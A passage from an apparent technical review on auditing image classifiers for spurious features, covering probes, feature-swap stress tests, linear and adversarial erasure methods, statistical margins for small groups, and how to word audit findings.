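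Residual use could explain why encoding was the better guide. Suppose a disease is harder to see in older patients, which lowers the network's sensitivity for them by six points, but the network also treats old age as evidence of disease, which raises it by six points. The gap in Boston is then zero. At a hospital with better images of older patients, the disease is no longer harder to see in them, but the network still uses age, so its sensitivity is six points higher for older patients. A network that encodes little about age can't produce much of this effect.

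These findings are correlations, though, and could have other causes. Settings such as the learning rate can affect both how strongly a network encodes age and how well it detects disease in each group. The decision threshold may also matter, because Yang and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset, and moving it can change a gap even if the network doesn't use the attribute. When they balanced demographics and disease rates in the test set, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

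The reported p-value for choosing networks by low encoding instead of a small gap is about 10⁻⁹⁴, which is too small to come from a comparison of 42 settings. It probably comes from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the same settings, so it greatly overstates the evidence.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly the feature extractor in a network for detecting effusion encoded age. They did this by adding a second head that predicted age and scaling its gradient up, down or below zero. They trained 125 such networks on each of three datasets: the original, one with a stronger correlation between age and effusion, and one with that correlation removed.

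With the stronger correlation, networks that encoded age more were clearly less fair (a rank correlation of 0.67). With the correlation removed, there was no significant relationship between encoding and fairness. Brown and colleagues then compared networks that encoded age about equally well, where probes predicted age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data. Features can therefore contain a lot of information about age while the network's errors barely depend on age.

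A performance gap between groups doesn't show that a network uses the feature either. A skin-disease classifier encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, but varying how strongly it encoded age did not systematically change its fairness. Varying the encoding requires training many networks, so this method tests a training recipe rather than a single finished network.

Erasing information from the features is a more direct intervention. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) removed the age information that a linear model could extract from one chest X-ray network's features. The gap in missed diagnoses for patients under 40 then fell from 0.167 to 0.054, which suggests that classifiers using the original features had relied on age.

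### Stress tests for a fixed network

The most direct test is to swap the spurious feature and leave the core feature unchanged. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) does this with chest X-rays, after training networks on images in which a different symbol usually marks each diagnosis. One test set has the symbol on every image with the diagnosis, and another has it on every image without the diagnosis. A network that depends on the symbols should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second. D'Amour and colleagues call a test contrastive if it compares altered versions of the same input. Such a test avoids a weakness of worst-group accuracy, which compares groups made up of different photographs.

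The auditor should record changes in the score as well as in the predicted label. Suppose a head gives the core feature a weight of 2.20 and two spurious features a weight of 1.39 each. If all three features agree with the label, swapping one spurious feature leaves a score of 2.20, so the label doesn't change. Swapping both leaves 2.20 − 2.77 = −0.57, and the prediction is wrong. Alavi found the same problem in networks trained with eight redundant cues. A test that counted changed labels found none of the cues in three of five runs, whereas a test based on scores found all eight.

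A swap can also affect the network in ways unrelated to the feature. When Li and colleagues added the carton watermark to every ImageNet validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its average predicted probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Many of the new errors were therefore probably predictions of other classes, perhaps because the watermark covers part of the object. A placebo swap, such as replacing one lake background with another lake, helps to separate these effects from the feature's influence. When Alavi compared swaps only with minor edits such as flipping or cropping, 10 of 30 placebos looked like real effects, but none did when the comparison was a placebo.

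Some swaps fail to change the feature. In Alavi's experiments with an image-generation model, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. An auditor who relied on such edits could conclude that a network ignores the background even though most of the test images still had the original type.

To weaken the core signal, the auditor can fade or blur the bird and leave the background sharp, which is possible with composite images such as those in Waterbirds. Blurring the whole image is less informative because it weakens both signals. If it halves both, the 80% head computes 1.10·c + 0.69·s, and c still determines the prediction. A real network will lose some accuracy on faint birds even if it ignores the background, so the evidence that it still uses the background is an accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds that widens as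 the bird fades. In the two-feature model, the core strength below which s determines the prediction equals the ratio of the weight on s to the weight on c, which is 63% for the 80% head.

To vary both together, the auditor repeats the swap at each level of core strength. The network with the gated unit passes every swap on clear images, and it would also pass a fading test on images whose backgrounds all match. It fails only when a faint bird appears on a mismatched background. If the auditor suspects several spurious features, some of the tests should swap them together.

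A swap test also limits how much the swap can raise the error rate. An image that the network misclassifies after the swap was either misclassified before or had its prediction changed, so

error after the swap ≤ error before + share of predictions that changed

Alavi extends this bound to allow for sampling error and faulty edits. On held-out birds, the extended bound was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error rates were 1.6% to 1.8%. The bound applies only to the kinds of image and the individual swaps that the auditor tested. None of the gated network's predictions change on clear images, so its bound for those images is as low as possible, but it doesn't cover blurred ones.

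## Can the feature be removed from the representation, and at what cost?

If an extractor's output contained no trace of a spurious feature, no later head could use that feature, whatever data the head was trained on. Researchers have tried to remove spurious features by editing a trained extractor's output and by changing how the extractor is trained. Both approaches can make the feature much harder to recover, but neither has removed it completely from a realistic network without other losses.

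### Deleting units

The simplest edit is to delete the units that respond to the spurious feature. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried this on Waterbirds with pretrained extractors not trained on that dataset. They used integrated gradients to measure how much each of a ResNet-50's 2,048 units depended on the bird's pixels and how much on the background's. They kept the 100 units that depended most on the bird relative to the background, and trained a new head on them.

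Deleting units raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. A head that used all the units reached about 83% when water and land backgrounds were equally common in the training images, so deleting units achieved only a third of the possible gain. With DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, keeping the most bird-focused units made the results worse.

Darbinyan and colleagues did much better with weighted sums of units. They trained a linear autoencoder, which maps the feature vector to new coordinates from which the original can be approximately rebuilt. One block of coordinates had to predict the bird, another the background, and a third held the rest. They used group-balanced data and penalised statistical dependence between the bird and background blocks. A head that used only the bird block reached 78.7%, or 81.7% when they kept only the block's 20 main directions of variation.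 A linear map can therefore separate most of what individual units mix, but the bird block has only 128 numbers and discards most of the other information in the image.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* that deleting units did even less in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They tested an existing method that takes the 100 coordinates (of 512) most useful for predicting an attribute and replaces them with neutral values. Linear probes for gender, race and age each lost less than one percentage point.

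They suggest that the attributes share coordinates, but only part of their evidence supports this. The top 100 coordinates for gender include 37 of the top 100 for race and 31 of the top 100 for age. Race and age share 20, about as many as two random sets of 100 would share on average (19.5). The small effect on the probes is better evidence that the information is spread widely.

Their alternative is iterative null-space projection, the same repeated cycle of probing and projecting that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT.

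| Attribute removed | Original probe accuracy | 100 coordinates replaced | 1 direction removed | 5 directions removed | 10 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 values) | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Race (7 values) | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Age (9 values) | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

Removing ten directions for gender left the race and age probes almost unchanged, but removing ten for age cut the gender probe from 94.7% to 55.5% and the race probe from 71.4% to 30.8%.

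### Closed-form linear erasure

Removing one direction barely affects gender, even though gender has only two values, because the weights a probe uses to read a feature can be the wrong direction to remove. In the earlier example, one unit outputs c + s and another outputs c, on balanced data. A regression probe reads s with weights (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves c + s/2 in both units, so a new probe can still detect s.

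Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived an edit that avoids this problem. Let δ be the difference between the average feature vectors for water and land, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the features. For a feature with two values, and if Σ has an inverse, their formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ·[δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is a linear probe's estimate of how much of the spurious feature is in h. The formula subtracts that amount along δ, the direction in which the averages differ. In the example, the formula computes s with weights (1, −1) but subtracts it along (1, 0), which leaves only c in both units.

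After this edit, the average feature vectors for water and land are equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that this equality is necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the feature can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. It is sufficient because a linear predictor then gives water and land images the same average score, and for a convex loss, the average loss over each group is at least the loss at that score. A predictor that always outputs this score therefore does at least as well. Belrose and colleagues also proved that, among all linear edits that achieve guardedness (allowing a constant shift), theirs changes the features least in mean squared distance.

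The guarantee holds only for the images used to compute the averages, and new images will have slightly different averages. It also covers only linear predictors. In the earlier example where the background is the product of two units, the averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. For deep networks, the same paper proposes applying LEACE to every layer in turn, so that later layers are less likely to recover what remains.

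### When the spurious feature predicts the label

LEACE also doesn't use the label, which is a more serious problem for debiasing. As the section on probes showed, if features encode only the bird, the difference between their averages on water and land backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set is a multiple of the difference between their averages for waterbirds and landbirds. Making the first difference zero also makes the second zero, so a linear head can no longer learn to classify the bird. The only way to avoid this is to leave some background information within each class, so that it cancels the difference between the birds.

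He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a binary label and a binary attribute are associated, no edit can make the attribute linearly unpredictable both overall and within each class without also removing all linear signal about the label.

The two-feature model shows what LEACE does instead. On the biased data, the correlation between c and s is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Erasing s changes the extractor's output from (c, s) to

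(c − 0.72·s, 0)

Within each class, the output still depends on s. A head fitted to it gives the first number a positive weight, so the background now counts as evidence against the label it used to support. The output still has the same sign as c, so accuracy is 90% in every group. But the average output for y = +1 has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.15, and if the core feature were fainter, the reversed background would determine the sign.

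If we instead remove the difference between backgrounds within each class, the output is (c, 0), as intended. A probe on the biased data could still predict the background from c, because both correlate with the label, but this would not mean that the removal had failed. Fitting LEACE to group-balanced data gives the same result in this model.

He and colleagues adapted LEACE in this way and compared the two versions in a privacy setting, where a hospital shares feature vectors instead of images. On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, ordinary LEACE left the unwanted attribute detectable within classes for all four pretrained networks. On chest X-rays, the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. However, an attacker who saw only the edited features predicted the tube less well than someone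 who knew only the diagnosis, and that result alone might suggest that the features were safe to share.

The adapted version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE. It kept leakage within a set margin of LEACE's, so its advantage in this experiment was higher accuracy rather than stronger protection.

### Adversarial training

Yang and colleagues used adversarial training on chest X-rays. This method trains the extractor against a second classifier, the adversary, and is meant to prevent the extractor from encoding the feature in the first place.

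Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested how much information survives. The task is to judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the SNLI dataset, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can be right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer, partly because negation words go with contradiction, as in MultiNLI. Each adversary therefore tries to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. With n adversaries, the encoder minimises

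(1 − λ)·(loss of the main classifier) − (λ/n)·(sum of the adversaries' losses)

while every adversary minimises its own loss. The setting λ determines how much the encoder sacrifices to defeat them.

After training, the encoder was frozen and 20 new hypothesis-only classifiers were fitted to its representations. With 2,048-dimensional features, the best classifier was 66% accurate when the encoder had been trained without an adversary, 62% with one adversary and 53% with twenty. The feature was easier to remove from smaller representations. With 256 dimensions, one adversary reduced the best classifier's accuracy from 65% to 44%.

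An encoder can defeat a particular adversary without removing the spurious feature s. If the adversary has learned a positive weight on s, flipping the sign of s raises its loss more than removing s would. The adversary then has to adapt, but a new classifier can still use s. This sign flip works less well against several adversaries with different weights.

The type of adversary also matters. After training against ten linear adversaries at 2,048 dimensions, a new linear classifier reached 56%, but one with hidden layers reached 66%. With five linear adversaries at 512 dimensions, the figures were 44% and 66%. After training against nonlinear adversaries, a nonlinear classifier still reached 60% or 62%.

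With one adversary, penalty weights (λ) of 0.9 or more reduced the bias but also sharply reduced accuracy on the main task. With twenty adversaries, accuracy held up even at the largest weights. Stacey and colleagues also report that removing more of the bias improved accuracy on other datasets, by 2.5 points on average with twenty adversaries. Most of this average comes from two of the thirteen datasets, which gained 12.2 and 13.5 points. The other eleven gained 0.6 points on average. Removal probably helped with some distribution shifts, but this is not strong evidence of a general benefit.

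### Aligning the averages within each class

Deng and colleagues add a penalty to training that pulls together the average features of examples with the same label and different values of the spurious feature. They call it BiasFlow Regularization. The training loss becomes

L = L_base + λ·D

where L_base is the loss of the original method and D is the within-class distance from the section on group-robust training. They mostly set λ to 20, phase it in after the first few epochs, and need labels for the spurious feature.

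The method computes its averages from small batches of images, which often contain too few examples of rare groups. With ordinary sampling, a CelebA batch of 128 contains about one blond man on average, and the method needs at least two to compute a new average. Only about 30% of batches would have that many. In the rest, the penalty uses a stored average for blond men, which may be out of date, and can change only the features of blond women.

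The table shows results on CelebA with the penalty, averaged over three seeds. Brackets show the change from the same method without the penalty. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | Gender probe | New head, biased data | Whole network, 30 more epochs on biased data | New head for "smiling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.0% (−13.2) | 44.6% (+4.6) | 42.6% (+1.7) | 76.9% (+2.7) |
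| LfF | 61.4% (−29.2) | 60.0% (+15.2) | 46.1% (−0.8) | 70.2% (−0.8) |
| DebiAN | 65.2% (−27.6) | 52.6% (+7.2) | 45.7% (+2.0) | 69.5% (−3.4) |
| DFR | 67.5% (−24.4) | 44.4% (+2.2) | 63.5% (+19.8) | 73.5% (+0.8) |
| JTT | 86.6% (−6.8) | 42.2% (+5.7) | 44.8% (+2.0) | 68.0% (−3.3) |
| Group DRO | 72.2% (−20.3) | 64.1% (+23.4) | 44.4% (+1.8) | 79.6% (+5.6) |

Group DRO benefits most in the head-refit test. With the penalty, a new head fitted to biased data reaches 64.1% instead of 40.7%, and group DRO's own head improves slightly, from 86.3% to 88.0%. A head fitted to balanced data on the same features reaches 84.4%, so the penalty only partly protects against refitting on biased data. Equal averages ensure that a linear head gives men and women with the same hair colour the same average score, but their error rates can still differ if the scores are more spread out for one gender. The shortage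 of blond people in the biased training data may also explain some of the remaining gap.

The protection mostly disappears when all layers resume training. After 30 epochs of ordinary training on the biased data, the group DRO network falls to 44.4% with the penalty and 42.6% without it. One would expect this if some gender information survived, because a faint feature returns quickly when the extractor and the head train together.

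DFR appears to be an exception, at 63.5%, but its standard deviation over three seeds is 12.7 points. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 44.4% that a new head reached on frozen DFR features trained with the penalty. More seeds would show whether the penalty's effect lasts for DFR.

The penalty also has to use averages within each class. In a test with one seed, Deng and colleagues instead penalised variation along the line between the overall averages for men and women, which also reflects differences in hair colour. This lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy from 79.6% to 38.3%, whereas the within-class penalty raised it to 81.1%.

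The penalty also improved results on other datasets, but by varying amounts. It raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 56.7% to 82.7% for ERM and from 74.1% to 87.5% for group DRO, but hardly changed it for JTT on Waterbirds. On ImageNet with a watermark added to half the training images, the penalty raised accuracy on watermarked test images from 52.6% to 75.6% and left accuracy on clean images at 76.0%.

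That baseline of 52.6% is surprisingly low. A network trained with watermarks on half its images should be robust to them, yet it scored only about three points higher than the standard ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues tested with their carton watermark. The ImageNet gain therefore needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### What else is lost

The penalty reduced information about some other attributes along with information about gender. For group DRO, it lowered probe accuracy from 88.4% to 67.8% for lipstick, from 85.5% to 70.2% for heavy makeup and from 77.6% to 68.7% for "attractive", a label that CelebA's annotators assigned. Probe accuracy for narrow eyes, brown hair and an open mouth changed by less than half a percentage point.

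The lipstick figure overstates the damage to information other than gender. Lipstick and gender have a correlation of 0.79 in CelebA, so a probe could predict lipstick from gender alone with roughly 89% accuracy. The original lipstick probe was no more accurate than that, so it may have been relying on gender.

Other losses can't be explained this way. With DebiAN, accuracy for an open mouth fell from 74.3% to 61.2%, although the correlation with gender is only 0.10. With DFR, accuracy for black hair fell by 9.9 points, where the correlation is 0.11. Anyone who needed those attributes would be worse off, which may help explain why the smiling results are mixed. JTT's fall of 3.3 points on smiling is well beyond the variation between seeds, but the falls for LfF and DebiAN are not.

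Removal can also hurt performance on the task it was meant to improve. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of editing CLIP's features on UrbanCars, which has two spurious cues. The methods rely on a written description of the spurious feature, which comes from a person for FairerCLIP and from a language model for RoboShot, PRISM and PRISM-mini.

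| Features given to a new linear head | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP features | 81.2% | 38.7% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| RoboShot | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| FairerCLIP | 50.8% | 8.1% |
| PRISM | 61.5% | 3.2% |

In the worst group, both cues point to the wrong class. Judging by the percentages, this group has only 62 images, of which two were classified correctly with PRISM and 24 with the original features. Even with so few images, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

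Wrong descriptions were part of the problem. When Mertia and colleagues gave PRISM and PRISM-mini the true spurious features, worst-group accuracy rose to 17.7% and 21.0%, still well below the accuracy with the original features. They point out that the text directions for the two cues overlap (cosine similarity 0.58), so removing one can leave part of the other for the head to use.

But such a remnant can't easily explain why accuracy fell below the baseline. In the worst group, both cues push the head toward the wrong class, so weakening either should help if the information about the car is intact. The fall in average accuracy suggests their other explanation, that the edits also removed information about the car. Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in text classifiers, and they regard the difficulty of isolating a concept's own features as a general limit on concept removal.

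Some edits did help. FairerCLIP did badly with a new linear head, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 58.1% when CLIP classified images by comparing them with text prompts. PRISM beat the original features on two datasets with one spurious feature, though not on Waterbirds. Mertia and colleagues also trained their own linear map, which pushes apart images of different classes whose features are unusually similar, because 95% of such pairs shared at least one spurious cue. With a new linear head, the map reached 81.2% worst-group accuracy without labels for the cues.

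### Whether to remove it

The case for removal is strongest when someone else will use the extractor. A hospital that fits a new head to its own photographs may not know that a patch is a spurious feature, and may have too few unusual cases to balance the groups. Removing the feature once can protect all these users, whereas a balanced head protects only those who keep it. Group DRO with the within-class penalty and the linear autoencoder on Waterbirds both made frozen features much safer for a head trained on biased data. When the feature is also private, as a chest tube may be, removal limits what users of the extractor can learn about patients.

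One argument for keeping the feature is that nobody knows in advance which information a later task will need. Age, for example, may be a spurious feature for one diagnosis and a core feature for another. Some removal methods, by design, discard far more than the spurious feature. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that moves the features of every image towards an estimated unbiased average for its class. It reports worst-group accuracy about 20 points above ERM without using labels for the spurious feature. In the paper's mathematical model of the method, the best transformation sets every feature unrelated to the label to zero. This suits a single classifier but would make the transformed features nearly useless for other tasks.

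Keeping the feature also helps with monitoring. An auditor can use a probe that recognises patches to find unlabelled images with patches and check the classifier's errors on them. Removing the feature can prevent this check without making the classifier safe. He and colleagues note that after LEACE, a linear probe fitted to the same images as the edit performs at chance by construction. A nonlinear classifier might still recover the feature.

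The two positions conflict less when the developer removes the feature by editing a trained extractor's output. The developer can then keep the original features for audits and other tasks, and release only the edited ones to users who train their own heads. With a penalty during training, the developer would have to train and store a second network to have both versions. Neither approach protects against a user who has the extractor's weights and trains all its layers on biased data.

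## Which tests should an auditor run, and what may be claimed from each?

The right tests depend on what will happen to the classifier after the audit. If its weights will never change, the auditor mainly needs to know whether it uses the spurious feature now. If someone will retrain it or build on its features, the auditor also needs to know what it encodes and how later training could change the use of that information.

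The main tests for a frozen classifier are measuring its accuracy in every group and swapping the spurious feature at several strengths of the core feature. Probing is less important because a dormant feature cannot affect a fixed network's predictions. A probe is still worth running if the classifier will be used at new sites, since the chest X-ray networks that encoded demographic attributes least had smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals.

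If the owner retrains the classifier, the auditor should also run the head-refit test and a trial of the owner's usual training, on data with the correlation the owner expects. The head-refit test alone is too lenient if retraining will update all layers. After each update, the auditor has to repeat the tests of current use, because the old results came from a different network.

If the developer passes the network on as a feature extractor, the recipient will discard the head, so the head's accuracy hardly matters. The auditor should probe the features and refit heads for the original task and at least one other. A recipient who gets the weights can train every layer, so the auditor should also test the network after training all of it.

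| Test | Access | Labels | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each group | outputs | class and spurious feature | The classifier reaches this accuracy in every group, on images like these | The classifier does not use the feature |
| Swapping the feature in the input | outputs, editable inputs | class, to count errors | The swap changes the output by this much on these images | The feature has no effect on other images |
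| Attribution map | gradients, or features and head weights | location of the cue, to score the map | The method assigns this much of the score to this region | The features do not encode the cue |
| Head's sensitivity to a feature direction | features and head weights | class and spurious feature | The head responds this strongly to this direction | The direction represents the feature and nothing else |
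| Probe with balanced groups | features | class and spurious feature | This type of probe can recover the feature | The classifier uses the feature, or, if the probe fails, the feature is absent |
| Head refit on biased data | features, training data | class to fit, both to test | A new head trained this way has this worst-group accuracy | The current head uses the feature |
| Continued training of all layers | weights, training data | class to train, both to test | Accuracy changes this much under this training schedule | Other data or schedules would give the same result |
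| Label-free search | depends on the method, often features and gradients | usually class | These cues deserve a direct test | The classifier uses no other spurious feature |

### How many images a claim needs

If a classifier gets a share p of n independent test images right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a margin of five percentage points either way for an accuracy of 86% on the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set. The table shows the margin at the same accuracy for the smallest groups in three datasets, using the counts from Izmailov and colleagues.

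| Group | Images | Margin at 86% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds validation set, waterbirds on land | 133 | ±5.9 points |
| CelebA validation set, blond men | 182 | ±5.0 points |
| MultiNLI validation set, entailment with negation words | 613 | ±2.7 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. A margin of two points would need about 1,160 images of blond men, and a margin of one point about 4,600. CelebA has only about 1,750 such images across its training, validation and test sets.

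Variation between training runs is separate from the uncertainty that comes from having few test images. Deng and colleagues report 86.3% ± 0.5 for group DRO on CelebA, where 0.5 is the standard deviation over three seeds. All three networks were tested on the same few blond men, so the 0.5 leaves out the uncertainty about how well they would do on other blond men. An auditor who is approving one network should report the margin of error from sampling the test images.

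The problem is much worse in small medical datasets. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* imitated them with 800 training and 200 validation images, including eight training images and two validation images from the smallest group. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one network is right 60% of the time in that group and another is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the worse network scores at least as high as the better one in 45% of such validation sets.

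Some groups are empty. In the chest X-ray data that Izmailov and colleagues used, a chest drain is the spurious feature for a collapsed lung, and they knew of no healthy patients with a drain. An auditor with those images cannot measure how often a drain causes a false alarm. The dataset also has several images of some patients, so the images are not fully independent and the formula understates the margin of error.

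Labelling errors matter most in small groups. If 1% of the 2,874 blond women in CelebA's validation set were mislabelled as men, they would make up 29 of the 182 people labelled as blond men. A classifier that identified hair colour correctly for 95% of those women and 50% of the real blond men would appear to score 57% on blond men. The auditor should check the labels of the smallest group by hand, which takes little time for 182 photographs.

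A finding of no effect needs a margin too. If a swap changes none of 180 predictions, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1.7%, at 95% confidence. The auditor should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that size. An interval that includes zero may only mean that the test was too small to detect an effect.

### Keeping the audit data separate

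Developers often use the validation set several times. Izmailov and colleagues fit balanced heads to CelebA's validation images and also use validation accuracy to stop training early, so they report their results on a separate test set. If a developer has reused CelebA's validation images in this way, all 182 blond men in them have influenced the classifier, and accuracy on those men will tend to be too high.

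Choosing a checkpoint is enough to cause this. Suppose ten checkpoints are all 86% accurate on blond men in general, and their sampling errors on the 182 validation images are independent. The best of the ten will score about 90% on those images, on average. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

The choice of checkpoint can also greatly change the worst-group accuracy of the classifier the customer gets. In a single-seed test by Deng and colleagues, a JTT network with a strong penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 0% at the checkpoint with the best average accuracy, and 73.9% at the one with the best worst-group accuracy.

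Methods that claim not to need group labels may still have used them to select models. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) points out that LfF and JTT do this with validation labels for the spurious feature. The paper used the same labels to train a predictor of the spurious feature, then ran group DRO on the predicted groups. This beat all the earlier debiasing methods it compared by 4.8% on average, so the validation labels contain a good deal of information.

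The auditor can fit probes to images that the developer used to choose a checkpoint, but must measure the probes' accuracy on fresh images. If no fresh images exist, the auditor has to collect some. No person should appear in both the images used for fitting and the fresh ones.

The auditor should also record which checkpoint each test used. Deng and colleagues withdrew a statement that their DFR and ERM networks had identical features, because their code had trained the two separately.

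### When nobody has named the feature

Most tests in the table need someone to name and label the spurious feature. Several recent methods search for candidate features without such labels, and they produce different kinds of output.

Some tests flag training images. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applies a fixed perturbation to every training image of a fully trained network. Images that break the spurious correlation change their predicted class far more often than the others, because the network has fitted them individually rather than by a shared rule. Rebalancing the Waterbirds training data with the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. An auditor still has to inspect the flagged images to work out what they have in common.

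Other tests point to parts of an image or to internal concepts. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes one image patch at a time and was tested on ImageNet. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces which concepts inside a vision transformer feed into others, and gives examples for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". For models that match images with text, *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses automatic captions and a language model to describe unexpected associations. Its validation includes checking whether the features it identifies predict which images the model retrieves.

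Vitry and colleagues provide the most useful validation for an auditor, because they also tested networks trained without a spurious correlation. Their method gives each concept a bias score and flags those above 0.55. Suppressing the flagged concepts in biased networks raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds, while suppressing random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, suppressing the flagged concepts raised it from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression gave 45.4%, but with a spread of 17.9 points between runs, so the comparison is weak.

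The paper concludes that the method does not detect biases where none exist. In networks trained on digits with random colours, no concept scored above 0.7, and the flagged concepts had almost no correlation with colour. Yet the method still flagged between one and two concepts per network on average, and suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy. A successfully debiased classifier probably resembles these networks more than the biased ones, so a flagged concept is not enough to show that debiasing failed.

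The method can also miss a real bias, because it depends on the classifier's mistakes and a debiased classifier makes few of them. Vitry and colleagues suggest using stress tests to produce more mistakes, and the test images must contain the spurious feature. On CelebA, the concepts the method flagged included hair length, eye make-up and dark backgrounds, none of which matches gender closely.

If an auditor tests twenty harmless cues at a 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one cue will appear to have a real effect. The auditor should therefore treat the results of a search as hypotheses and test each one on fresh images, preferably by swapping the cue.

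### Guidance on internal evidence

Official standards were still unfinished in 2025. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) expected the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to need more time, and called for standard metrics suited to each context. Recent research on auditing language models offers some guidance on treating evidence from inside a model.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changes a model's activations along a chosen concept and often finds substantial bias where tests of inputs and outputs show little. A different kind of input test supported those findings. Confirming results with an input test is good practice for image classifiers too, since changing activations may push a network into states that no real image would produce.

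More access to a model's internals does not always help an auditor. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in 163 models. Three internal methods helped it find racial bias, but one of them, steering, lowered the recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

An internal finding can also make a report more persuasive without making it more accurate. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared reports on 60 cases and included a control in which the internal evidence came from the wrong case. Internal evidence changed what the reports cited, but the cited evidence was not necessarily valid. An auditor could run a similar control by showing reviewers attribution maps from another network and checking whether they reach the same conclusion.

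### One audit, from results to report

Suppose a company wants to use a debiased hair-colour classifier unchanged for a year and then retrain it. The developer used CelebA's validation images to choose the checkpoint, so the auditor measures everything on the test images, which include 180 blond men. The results below are invented.

The auditor adds a shirt collar, a cue that goes with gender in CelebA, instead of trying to swap gender itself. The auditor then subtracts the effect of adding a plain neckline from the effect of adding the collar. Before starting, the auditor decides that a change of 0.1 in the log-odds of "blond" would matter.

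| Test | Invented result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on blond men | 155 of 180 (86%) | 80% to 90% |
| Accuracy on blond women | 1,820 of 2,000 (91%) | 90% to 92% |
| Fall in log-odds from a collar, clear photographs | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| Fall in log-odds from a collar, faded hair colour | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 |
| Gender probe, all four groups equal in size | 619 of 720 (86%) | 83% to 88% |
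| New head on the original biased data, accuracy on blond men | 75 of 180 (42%) | 35% to 49% |

The gap between blond women and blond men is 4.9 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 10.1, so the data are compatible with no gap or with a large one. On clear photographs, the whole interval for the collar's effect is below 0.1. On photographs with faded hair, the interval reaches 0.1 or more, so the collar could still have an effect that matters. The probe shows that the network encodes gender, and the new head's accuracy is a reason for concern about next year's retraining.

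The report could then read:

> We tested this checkpoint on images that the developer had not used. It classified 86% of blond men correctly (95% interval 80% to 90%). Gender can be recovered from its features. Our tests detected no use of gender, but we varied only collars and cannot rule out an effect when hair colour is faint. When we trained a new head on the original data, accuracy on blond men was 42%. Our findings apply to this checkpoint with its current head, so the company should repeat the audit after any retraining.

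The same results do not support the summary "The bias has been removed." A reader would take it to mean that the network no longer encodes gender, which the probe's result contradicts, and that retraining is safe, which the new head's result gives good reason to doubt. The summary also makes a claim about every cue for gender, based only on a failure to detect an effect of collars.

| Finding | Unsound wording | Sound wording |
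|---|---|---|
| High accuracy in every group | "The classifier ignores gender." | "Accuracy was at least 86% in every group we tested." |
| Successful probe | "The classifier still relies on gender." | "A linear probe can recover gender from the features." |
| Failed probe | "The features contain no information about gender." | "A linear probe fitted to 728 images did not recover gender." |
| Low accuracy after a head refit | "The original head was using gender." | "A new head trained on the biased data was 42% accurate on blond men." |

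Published papers also contain such overstatements. In an appendix, Deng and colleagues describe their penalty as "preventing any head from exploiting" the spurious structure, whatever data the head is trained on. Their probe and head-refit results don't support this. They are more careful in the main text, where they say that lower probe accuracy does not certify erasure.
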